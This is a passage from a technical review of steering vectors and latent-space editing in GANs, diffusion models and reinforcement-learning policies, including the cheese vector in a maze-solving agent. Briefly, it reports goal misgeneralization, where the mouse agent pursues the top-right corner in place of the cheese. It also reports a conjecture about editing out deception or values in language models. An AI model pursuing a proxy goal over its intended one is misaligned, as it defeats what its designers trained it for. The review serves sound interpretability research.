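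Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, used principal component analysis (PCA). PCA takes a cloud of points and finds the direction along which they spread out most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. For StyleGAN, Härkönen and colleagues sampled a million random codes z, computed w for each and ran PCA on the results, which took about two minutes. To edit a face, a user moves its w along a component v,

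w′ = w + xv

where a slider sets the number x. The user watches what changes and gives the component a name.

PCA on z would be useless, because random codes spread equally in all directions. This is a problem for BigGAN, a generator of animals, buildings and other objects, which has no w. There, Härkönen and colleagues ran PCA on the activations of the first layer and used regression to find the matching direction in z. For a single component, the regression gives

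u = Σ xⱼzⱼ / Σ xⱼ²

where xⱼ is the coordinate of sample j on the component. Codes with positive coordinates are added and codes with negative ones subtracted, much as in a difference of means.

In a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the first component changed gender with few side effects, while the second mixed gender with head rotation. Applying the second component to only the first three layers gave a fairly pure rotation. In every generator tested, large changes in layout and viewpoint appeared only in the first 20 components. The first 100 of the 512 components accounted for 85 percent of the variance in w and for nearly all the visible detail of a face.

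In a generator of cats, fixing the first eight coordinates and randomising the other 504 kept the pose and camera angle roughly constant while the cat's appearance varied. Randomising only the first eight did the opposite. When eight random directions were used as a control, fixing them preserved almost nothing and randomising them changed almost nothing.

Components computed from one BigGAN category also worked in others. For example, Härkönen and colleagues computed a component from pictures of huskies that made the picture zoom in or out in every category they tried. Later components had less consistent effects, and a direction that made pictures bluer could suggest winter in one category and night in another.

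The effect of a step also depended on the starting face. The "wrinkles" edit aged adults but did almost nothing to children, and lipstick edits had little or no effect on men. Other edits also changed features that tended to appear together in the training photographs, so making a car sportier put it on an open road.

The control shows that the leading components are special, but the evidence for individual edits consists of selected pictures. StyleGAN2 offers more than 87,000 edits to choose from, since it has 512 components and 171 possible runs of consecutive layers. PCA also finds directions of large variation, and each of these may combine several properties. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, confirmed that GANSpace edits can be highly entangled. They got cleaner edits with independent component analysis,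 which finds coordinates that are as statistically independent as possible, not just uncorrelated.

### Directions in the weights

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, did without samples as well. Their method, SeFa, starts from the generator's first step, which multiplies the code by a matrix of weights A and adds a constant vector b:

y = Az + b

Moving the code by αn gives A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn, so the change αAn is the same for every face. SeFa looks for directions n of length 1 that make An as long as possible, assuming that a big change after the first step means a big change in the picture. The solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues, and a computer finds them in under a second. In StyleGAN, the method uses the matrices that pass w to each layer.

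Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN on 2,000 PGGAN faces. SeFa's directions raised the intended score almost as much as InterFaceGAN's for pose (0.51 against 0.53) and gender (0.55 against 0.59), but less for age (0.34 against 0.50). SeFa's gender direction also raised the age score by 0.46, compared with 0.20 for InterFaceGAN's. Labels therefore helped separate the attributes, although SeFa found strong directions for pose and gender without them.

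SeFa found no direction for glasses. The best candidate raised the glasses score by only 0.09. Its scores are identical to those of the gender direction, so the same eigenvector must have served for both, although Shen and Zhou's text says that age and glasses share a direction. Shen and Zhou explain that SeFa searches for large variations, and glasses are too small a variation to rank high. InterFaceGAN's glasses direction was also poor, raising the glasses score by 0.24 and the gender score by 0.37.

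SeFa did somewhat better than GANSpace. Its edits changed the attribute scores by 0.38 on average, compared with 0.33 for GANSpace, and people preferred them in 59 percent of comparisons. The number of useful directions SeFa finds depends on the layers. Ten people judged the top 50 directions for each group of layers in five generators. In the first layers, at most 15 per generator had an obvious effect or a clear meaning, but in the last layers between 34 and 50 did.

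### StyleSpace

A layer of StyleGAN2 contains many channels, each a grid of activations covering the whole picture. Before w reaches a layer, a linear map turns it into one number per channel, which sets how strongly that channel acts. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) studied the space of these 9,088 numbers, called StyleSpace or S.

They trained regressions to predict 31 facial attributes from the coordinates of each space. Disentanglement is 1 if every coordinate matters for at most one attribute, and completeness is 1 if every attribute depends on only one coordinate. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

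| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The first two measures concern single coordinates, so rotating the axes would change them. In Z the axes are arbitrary, so a low score there doesn't mean that the space lacks good directions. The result for S is more interesting because its axes come from the architecture.

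Wu and colleagues next looked for channels that affect only one part of the picture, such as the hair or the mouth. They found 1,871 among the 6,048 channels that control more than colour. For example, four channels control how visible the ears are, their shape and whether there is an earring.

To find the channel for a given attribute, they compared the average style numbers of faces that have it with the average over all faces, and ranked the channels by how far and how consistently the two differed. This method uses labels only to choose among existing channels, not to combine several into a new direction. Often 10 to 30 examples were enough. Of 26 attributes, 16 had at least one channel that controlled only that attribute, including gender and grey hair. The other ten, such as "young" and "chubby", had none, perhaps because such words cover several visible changes at once.

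Changing a single channel to edit gender, grey hair or lipstick affected other attributes less than using InterFaceGAN or GANSpace did, at every edit strength. When making hair grey, InterFaceGAN also added wrinkles, and GANSpace aged the rest of the face.

The drawback of this separation is that changing one channel alone usually produces a combination of style numbers that no w could produce, because the 512 numbers in w determine all 9,088 of them. With real photographs, searching for a code in S gave the most faithful copy but the least natural edits, while searching in W gave the least faithful copy but the most natural edits.

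### Straight lines and curved paths

All these edits follow straight lines. This is reasonable for small steps, because any smooth function is approximately linear over a short distance. Over a longer distance, the best direction can change. Suppose that all codes for one person's face lie on a circle of radius 10. An edit that follows a tangent is 0.05 away from the circle after 1 unit and 0.77 away after 4 units, so moving four times as far gives about 15 times the error.

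Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues, in *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)* (2022), tested this in StyleGAN2. Their method takes one set of features to change, such as the hair, and another to hold fixed, such as identity. At a given code it estimates how a small step δ would affect both, using matrices of slopes J:

maximise |J_change δ|² while keeping |J_fixed δ|² ≈ 0

The straight version calculates a direction once and follows it throughout, while the curved version recalculates the permitted directions after every step and projects the previous step onto them.

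Balakrishnan and colleagues started from 50 random faces and followed six paths of four steps each, changing either the hair or the positions of facial landmarks. They measured changes in identity with a face recognition network. Curved paths changed the hair and landmarks as much as straight ones but altered identity less. They plot this difference but don't give a single figure for its size. Both kinds of path start in the same direction, so the difference comes from the bending.

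For age, pose, smile and gender, the curved method did about as well as one fixed direction in most examples but failed more often, particularly for gender. If nearly all faces look clearly male or female, a small step barely changes the gender score, and noise can hide the slope. A direction fitted to the whole space avoids this problem. The curved method is also slow, taking 15 to 50 seconds per step for faces. Fixed directions are therefore still better for many simple attributes, but identity, which the recognition network represents with 512 numbers, needs local corrections.

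### Where diffusion models keep a latent space

Diffusion models, the kind of generator that Concept Algebra edits, turn random noise into a picture over many steps. The initial noise can serve as a latent code, but it is poorly suited to editing. A smile direction computed from it needed more than 200 labelled examples to work well.

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, looked at activations inside the network instead. The usual design at the time, the U-Net, shrinks the picture to a small grid and then enlarges it. They called the activations at the narrowest point, over all the steps, h-space. They reported that a direction in h-space has the same effect on different pictures and works consistently across steps, that moving further along it strengthens the effect, and that the effects of different directions add up.

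*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) repeated much of the GAN research in diffusion models. PCA on h-space, the semantic latent space of the title, found directions for pose, gender, age and smiling without labels. Moving the same distance in a random direction changed the picture only slightly, and moving further ruined it. Subtracting an unsmiling person's activations from a smiling person's, then adding the difference to a third person's, made the third person smile. Averaging over a few labelled pictures was enough to find a smile direction.

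These directions were badly entangled. Haas and colleagues measured the side effects with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption. They then projected the other four directions out of each one. The entries are changes in CLIP score.

| Direction | Intended effect, before | Intended effect, after | Largest side effect, before | Largest side effect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
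| Smile | 0.26 | 0.24 | gender, 0.31 | glasses, 0.20 |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.38 | age, 0.68 | hat, 0.36 |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.59 | gender, 0.66 | glasses, 0.38 |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.39 | age, 0.58 | smile, 0.20 |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.44 | gender, 0.66 | smile, 0.13 |

Before projection, three of the five directions changed some other attribute more than their own, and afterwards none did. But the glasses direction's effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36, and the age direction still added glasses almost as strongly as before (0.38, down from 0.40). As in StyleGAN's W, directions at right angles to each other did not necessarily have separate effects.

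A direction in h-space contains more numbers than one in a GAN. In the face model that Haas and colleagues used, it has 512 × 8 × 8 = 32,768 for each step. Much of the direction concerns position, which may be why the method worked less well for churches and bedrooms than for faces that all have their eyes and mouths in the same place. H-space also doesn't hold all the information about an image, because the U-Net has connections that bypass its narrowest point. When Haas and colleagues swapped the activations of two people, features such as gender switched but the backgrounds stayed. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) concludes that it is unclear which part of a diffusion model should count as its latent space.

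Like SeFa, *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) finds directions in a model's weights. It takes directions for gender, age and expression from the weights of a diffusion model's self-attention layers, which pass information between parts of the picture.

### Diffusion transformers and flow models

Many newer generators replace the U-Net with a transformer, which divides the picture into patches and passes a vector for each through a stack of blocks. These vectors, and those for the words of the prompt, are called tokens. A transformer has no narrow point like the U-Net's, so researchers add vectors to the outputs of the blocks. Flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models, predict a velocity, which specifies how the noisy picture should change to become clean.

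Contrastive steering also applies directly to newer generators. *SHIFT* (2026) subtracts the activations for prompts such as "an elephant" from those for "an elephant in cyberpunk style", then averages the differences over many pairs, keeping a separate vector for each text token.

Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, asked whether a straight line between the two extremes of an attribute passes through the stages in between. They gave the FLUX.1 model prompts for five stages of an attribute, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, starting from the same noise each time. For hair, ageing and other attributes, the middle stages were not on the line. As they moved along the line, the picture barely changed for a while and then jumped to the other extreme.

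Their alternative, KANSteer, fits a curve γ through all five stages. It estimates the current position t on the curve and adds

γ(t + α) − γ(t)

to the activations. If γ is a straight line, this is α times a fixed vector, so ordinary steering is a special case. With the same training pictures in FLUX.1-schnell, the curve raised a score for how well the change in the picture matched the change in the prompt from 0.108 to 0.170. FID, a distance between the generated pictures and a reference set, fell from 47.9 to 28.6. A more flexible curve should fit its own training stages better, but Butt and colleagues also left out the later stages in another test, and the curve still predicted them better than the line did.

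The strongest quantitative case for fixed vectors in these models comes from a different task, improving generators with reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts the weights to raise a score. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) took the original version of each RL-trained generator, froze its weights and added fixed vectors to its block outputs. The vectors were the same for every prompt, token and starting noise. The model SD3.5-M had 188 of them, with separate sets for the early and late steps, and together they contained 1.5 percent as many numbers as a standard RL weight update.

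Meral and colleagues adjusted the vectors until the steered model's velocities matched those of the RL-trained model as closely as possible, without using the reward. Their baseline was the mean difference between the two models' activations. The table gives the share of RL's improvement that each kind of vector reproduced on test prompts.

| Model and reward | Mean difference | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|
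| SD3.5-M, human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M, human preference, second RL variant | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M, correct text in the picture | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M, correct objects and arrangement | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev, human preference | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev, second preference score | 79.0% | 96.3% |

The same vectors help a model write different words in different images, even though they contain no information about the prompt. The frozen network must supply that information. In SD3.5-M, image tokens draw information from the prompt's tokens. When Meral and colleagues made the image tokens use the original model's unsteered text activations instead, most of the gain in text and preference scores disappeared. The vectors appear to help the network make better use of abilities it already had.

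There is less evidence for video, because only two of the six RL-trained video models that Meral and colleagues examined had clearly improved on their reward. Fitted vectors reproduced 112 percent of the gain in one and 90 percent in the other, with an uncertainty range of 76 to 106 percent for the second. Many vectors together raise a broad score, so these results don't show a single direction for a single meaning.

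The baseline's failure matters for contrastive steering, which relies on mean differences. For human preference in SD3.5-M, the mean pointed roughly the right way but was too short, and lengthening it recovered much of the missing gain. For text, the part of the fitted vectors at right angles to the mean kept 96 percent of their benefit. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar failure when steering a model towards the kuvasz, a dog breed. A classifier recognised the breed in 6.2 percent of pictures made with a mean difference and 30.5 percent of those made with a learned direction. When a mean difference gives a poor result, another fixed vector may therefore still work.

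## Adding and subtracting directions in a maze-solving policy

A policy outputs probabilities over actions, so researchers have to judge a direction by what the agent does, whereas they can judge a smile direction in a face generator by looking at the pictures. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested directions this way in an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. They computed vectors from pairs of nearly identical mazes, then added or subtracted them while the network ran. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), most of them from the same team, had already described many of the results in a blog post of the same title.

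### A mouse with two destinations

The agent appears in the game as a mouse. Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained the network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a study of agents that keep their skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal. At every step, the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. It has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the picture.

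The mouse was trained with reinforcement learning in 100,000 randomly generated mazes and rewarded for reaching the cheese, which was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When Di Langosco and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere after training, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes walked past it towards the top-right corner. Occasionally it stopped somewhere else.

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to any square. The routes to the cheese and to the corner usually start out together and then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They examined 5,239 mazes with a decision square and cheese outside the training region, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. Three distances predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the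 number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The shorter each distance was, the more likely the mouse was to reach the cheese.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the policy has several goals and that the situation determines which one prevails. They also argue that visual closeness to the cheese matters separately from the length of the path to it, but the evidence for this is weaker. Leaving out the straight-line distance to the cheese lowered the accuracy only to 81.7 percent, and in four of the 13 networks, the estimated effect of that distance was zero or in the opposite direction.

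### Computing the cheese vector

Mini and colleagues worked with the activations about halfway through the network. At that point there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that covers the whole picture, which makes 128 × 16 × 16 = 32,768 numbers. To compute the cheese vector for a maze, they placed the mouse on its start square at the bottom left, ran the network and recorded these numbers. They then removed the cheese from the picture, ran the network again and subtracted the second set of numbers from the first:

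v = A(cheese, start) − A(no cheese, start)

where A stands for the 32,768 activations. This is contrastive steering with a single example on each side. The two pictures differ only in the cheese, so there are no accidental differences to average out.

The mouse then moves through the maze as usual, except that at every step the program adds αv to the activations before the remaining layers run. The coefficient α is −1 to subtract the vector and +1 to add it.

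In one channel, for example, most cells have a value of about −0.2, but cells at the cheese's location are about 0.6. The cheese vector's entries for those cells are therefore about 0.8, and subtracting them brings the cells back to about −0.2.

### Why the subtraction could have failed

On the start square, the result follows from the definition:

A(cheese, start) − v = A(no cheese, start)

The later layers receive exactly the numbers they would receive if there were no cheese. But the program uses the same v after the mouse has moved to another square p, and there the subtraction reproduces the activations of a cheese-free maze only if

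A(cheese, p) − A(no cheese, p) = A(cheese, start) − A(no cheese, start)

This is the parallelogram rule applied to the presence of cheese and the position of the mouse instead of royalty and gender. Training on reward doesn't guarantee that the rule will hold, and Turner, who supervised the project, was puzzled that the method worked at all in such a nonlinear network.

The architecture partly explains why the equation holds. Convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring cells. By the middle of the network, the cheese can affect at most a 10-by-10 block of each 16-by-16 grid, and only a 5-by-5 block if it is in a corner of the picture. Similar limits must apply to the mouse. In cells that the mouse does not affect from either position, the cheese makes the same difference both times, so the equation holds exactly. It can fail only in cells that both the mouse and the cheese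 can affect, and there are more of these when the two are close together.

### Results in 100 mazes

Turner, Grietzer and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector in 100 mazes, computing a new vector for each. At the decision square, the median probability of stepping towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of heading for the corner rose substantially, while the probability of other actions, such as turning back, hardly changed. The mouse became noticeably more likely to go for the cheese in only one maze, by 0.005. Mini and colleagues also tried other coefficients, which made no appreciable difference.

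As a control, the team added random numbers about as large as the entries of the cheese vector. This made the mouse's movements incoherent, whereas after the subtraction it still navigated competently to other parts of the maze, so the vector's direction matters, not just its size. However, the published control is a plot of only one maze. A stricter version would restrict the random numbers to the cells the cheese can affect and report the results for all 100 mazes.

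According to Turner, the team subtracted the cheese vector at every available layer and picked the one where the effect looked interesting. The result for the 100 mazes is still informative, but it doesn't show that a cheese vector from an arbitrary layer would work.

Di Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 such networks, each with the cheese in a top-right region of a different size, from a single square to 15 by 15. Before trying the method on the other 14, Turner estimated an 80 percent chance that it would work on at least seven. It worked on nearly all of them. The network trained with the cheese always in the corner square never went out of its way for cheese, so it had no cheese-seeking to suppress. The 2-by-2 network rarely did, which made its result ambiguous, and the effect in the 14-by-14 network was less clean. Turner judged these results from plots and did not repeat the 100-maze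 measurement for each network.

### The top-right vector

Turner had tried and failed to find other useful vectors in January 2023. The next success came from an observation by Grietzer, who had noticed that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when the open squares of the maze extended further into that corner. Turner therefore opened a path to the extreme top right of a maze, ran the network on the altered and the original version with the mouse on its start square, and took the difference:

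u = A(path to the corner) − A(original maze)

(A formula in the paper by Mini and colleagues has the subtraction the other way round, but their appendix and Turner's post both give this order.)

Adding u made the mouse more likely to head for the corner in the 100 test mazes. In maze 0, the unmodified mouse went to the right-hand side but stopped well below the corner. With u added, it went all the way up. Adding u usually had less effect in small mazes, and in one it had none.

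The effect did not grow in proportion to the coefficient. In maze 0, a coefficient of 0.5 had a minor effect and a coefficient of 1 had a strong one. Coefficients of 5 and 10 had about the same effect as 1, and the mouse still moved sensibly. At 20, the policy broke down and the mouse became much more likely to move down or left, away from the corner. Face directions also have a limit on how far they can be scaled.

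Top-right vectors also transferred between mazes. The vector from maze 0 drew the mouse to the corner in maze 2. In maze 28, it made the mouse go up and then right, but not quite to the corner. A vector from maze 1, which is only three squares wide, drew the mouse to the middle of a much larger maze.

Turner also added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, so the two effects combined. Mini and colleagues had expected the vectors to interfere. They say the combination works "sometimes", and their evidence consists of examples.

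### Vectors that work in only one direction

Unlike a smile direction, neither maze vector worked both when added and when subtracted. Adding the cheese vector barely changed how likely the mouse was to head for the cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse less likely to head for the corner.

The probabilities may have changed little partly because they had little room to move. The median probability of going for the cheese was already 0.81, so in half the mazes it could rise by at most 0.19. In the other half it could have risen further but didn't. The top-right vector had even less room to have an effect at the decision square. The probabilities of the two routes can't add up to more than 1, so the median for the corner was at most 0.19 before the subtraction. But Turner also plotted the effect of the subtraction on every square of two mazes and found almost no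 change anywhere. In one of these, maze 0, the mouse normally heads towards the top right from most squares, so a weaker attraction should have been visible.

The asymmetry doesn't hold for every network. In the one trained with cheese in the top-right 6-by-6 region, adding the cheese vector did draw the mouse towards the cheese in maze 0. The vector otherwise had very similar effects on this network and the 5-by-5 one, and Turner had no explanation for the difference.

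Unlike the top-right vector, the cheese vector from one maze usually had no effect in another. For example, subtracting maze 0's cheese vector in maze 3 did not change the mouse's route.

### Does the vector change what the network sees?

Adding the cheese vector did not strengthen the agent's motivation to get cheese, and subtracting it did not work in every maze. The team had expected otherwise because they first assumed that the vector captured a general motivation to get cheese.

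Grietzer then suggested that the vector changes what the network detects at one place in the picture. Subtracting it removes the signal for cheese at that place. Adding it strengthens a signal that is already clear, which may not affect the later layers. If so, the vector should transfer to any maze with cheese in the same place, whatever the walls look like.

The team tested this with maze 795, which has the cheese in the same position as maze 0 but a different layout and colours. Maze 0's vector made the mouse ignore the cheese there as well. Vectors often still worked when the cheese was up to two squares away in each direction, but not much further. This range makes sense because the game has 25 squares per side and each channel has 16 cells per side, so a shift of two squares moves the pattern by only about 1.3 cells.

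A second test compared the modified network with the unmodified network in a maze without cheese. If the vector only hides the cheese, the mouse should behave the same way on every square under both networks. The two sets of probabilities were practically identical in mazes 0 and 12 but differed in maze 7. Mini and colleagues conclude that hiding the cheese is a good approximation of what the vector does but "is not the whole story". They give examples of both outcomes but don't count how often each occurs.

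Maze 7 may be an exception because it is only five squares wide. The mouse is always close to the cheese, so their blocks of affected cells always overlap. The subtraction is least likely to reproduce the activations of a cheese-free maze when these blocks overlap. A single small maze can't confirm this explanation, but the difference is not evidence that the vector also contains a motivation.

The same idea can explain the top-right vector, the difference in activations between a maze with an open path to the corner and one without. Adding it would make the later layers respond as if there were a path. Subtracting it should do nothing, because there is no path to remove. Mini and colleagues suggest instead that the policy tracks how important it is to reach the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. But that doesn't easily explain why subtracting the vector didn't lower the priority.

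The odd result with maze 1 also favours the perceptual explanation. The game places small mazes in the middle of the 25-by-25 grid and fills the rest with walls, so the top-right corner of a 3-by-3 maze is near the centre of the picture. In a larger maze, the vector drew the mouse to the centre, as expected if it marks a path at that location. A general preference for the top right should have drawn the mouse to the corner.

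The perceptual explanation also makes it less surprising that the two vectors combine successfully. If one removes a signal near the cheese and the other adds a signal near the corner, they mostly change different cells and are unlikely to interfere. But the explanation does not account for the 6-by-6 network's response when Turner added the cheese vector. That network's later layers may respond more strongly to an exaggerated signal, but no one has tested this.

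Turner, Grietzer and colleagues note that Hilton and colleagues had already made small edits to a network that plays CoinRun, another game, so that it no longer responded to particular objects. Hilton and colleagues found their edits by optimisation, whereas computing the cheese vector takes one subtraction.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The cheese vector changes activations in many channels, and Grietzer looked through them for a more specific signal. Channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less likely to seek the cheese, without other visible effects. The team found 11 channels, out of 128, whose positive values followed the cheese as it was moved around the maze.

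To test whether the later layers use this information, Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze while replacing the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze, a technique called resampling. If the channels matter only because they encode the cheese's location, resampling should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the locations differ, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it is in the other maze.

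In 200 mazes, resampling the channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. The location of the cheese is therefore a large part of what the channels contribute. The later layers must also use other information from these channels, because otherwise the action would never have changed when the cheese was in the same place.

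A second measurement gave a less impressive result. The researchers averaged the change in action probabilities caused by resampling over all the open squares of 30 mazes, then repeated this with 11 other channels chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

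As expected, the location of the cheese mattered only when the cheese channels were replaced. But even with the cheese in the same place, replacing them had a larger effect than replacing the random channels, although in theory it should have had none. The team suspects that the 11 cheese channels influence the output more than most channels do. They also note that an average over all squares can hide a few large changes at important junctions, which the test at the decision square detects.

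### Redirecting the mouse with one number

If the later layers use channel 55 to locate the cheese, a false signal in that channel should attract the mouse to a place the researchers choose. Mini and colleagues set a single cell of the channel to 5.5, about nine times its normal value at the cheese, and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

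The mouse most reliably reached targets near the route from the start square to the top-right corner, and it often failed to reach targets far from that route. It sometimes ignored the false signal under the modified policy, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese under the original one.

To measure this, the team removed the cheese and calculated how likely the mouse was to walk straight to each square when they targeted that square. Longer routes are harder to complete without a wrong turn, so they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the t correct steps:

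P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × π_t)^(1/t)

In mazes 13 squares wide, changing only channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all open squares, and setting one cell in each of the 11 channels to 1.0 gave 0.695. These averages describe the probability of each correct step, not the probability of reaching the target. A mouse that took each correct step with a probability of 0.647 would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only 1.3 percent of the time, or 2.6 percent with a probability of 0.695. The averages also combine squares that are easy to reach with others that the mouse almost never reaches. The clearest evidence that the edit works is that it raised the probability of reaching a target at every distance from the usual route, although that probability fell with distance.

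Changing all 11 channels worked better than changing channel 55 alone, even when the researchers used larger values for the single channel. Moving the real cheese to the target worked better still, so the network must also detect cheese in ways that the 11 channels do not capture.

At a false target, the other ten channels contain no sign of cheese, so channel 55 may need such a large value to make up for them. The need for a large value therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Grietzer's hypothesis that a stronger signal makes little difference once the cheese is visible. When the team changed all the channels together, a value of 1.0 was the most effective.

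Increasing one cell of channel 55 is a step along a direction in the 32,768-dimensional space, but the direction is different for each location in the maze. The team found no single "cheese" direction that works everywhere, whereas a single smile direction roughly works across faces.

### Motivation or belief

Turner, Grietzer and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A reader commenting on the post asked why it wasn't just the network's belief about where the cheese is, since that belief should change when the cheese moves. One of the researchers replied that by "motivation" they meant whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a target, including the signal for the target's location. Another reason they gave for the term was that different cheese channels seem to encourage the mouse to seek cheese under slightly different conditions.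 Channel 42, for instance, had a more local effect than channel 55.

Under that definition, changing a belief about location is one way of changing a motivation, and much of the disagreement is about words. On the practical side, the reader argued, and the researcher agreed, that editing beliefs would not be a reliable way to control a more capable agent, because it is hard to predict how a false belief would affect a complicated plan.

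The later layers may be a better place to look for something that pushes the mouse in a particular direction. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), an independent project on the same network, started with two mazes that differed in the position of one wall, so that the route to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 was much more active when the route led up, and channel 73 was much more active when it led right.

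With cheese in the training region, a high value in channel 121 almost always meant that going up led toward the cheese. With cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95 percent of the mazes where the value was high, but this usually took it away from the cheese. Editing the channel in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the share in which the mouse found it from 40 to 52 percent. The project's author proposes that many such channels each push the mouse toward one action and that the final layers add up these pushes. The modest improvement fits this explanation, since editing one channel out of many would have a limited effect. If the explanation is right, the preference for the top-right corner comes partly from channels that push up or right when they shouldn't, and the cheese vector, computed much earlier in the network, doesn't correct them.

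### The algebraic value-editing conjecture

Turner, Grietzer and colleagues generalized from the cheese vector to the algebraic value-editing conjecture, which is that equally simple arithmetic can deeply change many safety-relevant properties of a model without retraining. For example, a researcher could make a "niceness vector" by running a language model on prompts that invite nice replies and on prompts that invite unkind ones, then subtracting the second set of activations from the first. The researcher would add this vector whenever the model runs. They also considered subtracting deception from a model this way, and thought it probably wouldn't work but might.

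Turner recorded estimates of the probability that the method could quickly remove or change a language model's values. The first estimate, made when the cheese vector had worked in only a few mazes, was 60 percent. It fell to 35 percent by March 4, 2023, after attempts to find other vectors for the mouse had failed, and rose to 65 percent five days later because of further results and related work by others. In 2024, Turner wrote that the conjecture seemed to be true and called it "my most successful prediction ever", citing experiments in which added vectors had changed the output of language models.

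The maze results could not have supported the verdict, so those experiments have to support it on their own. The conjecture is about values, but the best explanation of both maze vectors is that they change what the network detects at particular places in a picture, and niceness has no location in a text. It is also impossible to add niceness to a prompt without changing anything else, whereas the team could do this with the cheese. A few other vectors had failed, so the two successful ones do not show how often the method works, even in this maze.

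The maze results support a limited form of the causal claim. A fixed vector from a single pair of pictures changed where a reward-trained policy went in 100 mazes and left its ability to navigate largely intact. But the change worked in only one direction and, for the cheese vector, only near one location. All 15 networks shared an architecture and a game, so their agreement is weak evidence about other agents. Later researchers tried similar vectors on an agent with several goals in the game Heist and on a gridworld agent, where contrastive steering failed.

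## Goals and plans in other game-playing policies

The mouse in the maze had to find one kind of object, and only one route led to it. Other policies have to collect several objects in order, push boxes without trapping them, or choose chess moves. Researchers have trained linear probes to decode goals and plans from the activations of such policies, and in several cases have tried to change the agent's behaviour by editing the representations those probes identified.

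### Keys and a gem in Heist

Heist belongs to the same collection of games as the maze. The agent has to reach a gem behind up to three locks, which it opens by collecting a blue, a green and a red key, in that order. A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town examined a policy that had mastered the game after about 800 million steps of reinforcement learning. The network is easier to study than the maze network because it has five convolutional layers instead of 15. When the author removed the locks so that the agent could walk straight to the gem, it still went for the blue key first about 93 percent of the time.

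Linear probes read two things from each layer: which object the agent was currently after, and which way it should move.

| Layer | Current target | Direction of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1a | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Convolutional 2a | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Convolutional 3a | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Convolutional 4a | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| Fully connected 1 | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Fully connected 2 | 76.8% | 67.3% |
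| Fully connected 3 | 20.4% | 21.1% |

The target is easiest to read in the middle of the network and the direction near the end, which suggests that the network identifies a target before it computes how to get there. The probe's failure on the first layer is puzzling, because 13 of that layer's channels could each detect a particular object with over 90 percent accuracy. The probe could in principle use those channels and ignore the rest, so it may have failed because of how it was trained rather than because the information was missing.

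In the maze network, 11 channels tracked the location of the cheese. The author expected to find similar channels for each key but found that the objects shared channels. The author sent the agent along the same path through a T-shaped maze four times, with a different object at the end each time, and recorded the average activation of each channel at every step. Each channel's four curves rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.956 in layer 3a and 0.931 in layer 4a. The curves had different heights, so a channel's level of activation indicated which object was present.

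One objection is that each channel may mix several separate detectors. To test this, the author trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a larger set and often separate such mixtures. The new features showed the same shared pattern.

If the level indicates the target, raising the level everywhere might change the target. The author placed the four objects in the arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks and added the same number c to every activation in a layer:

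A′ = A + c × (1, 1, …, 1)

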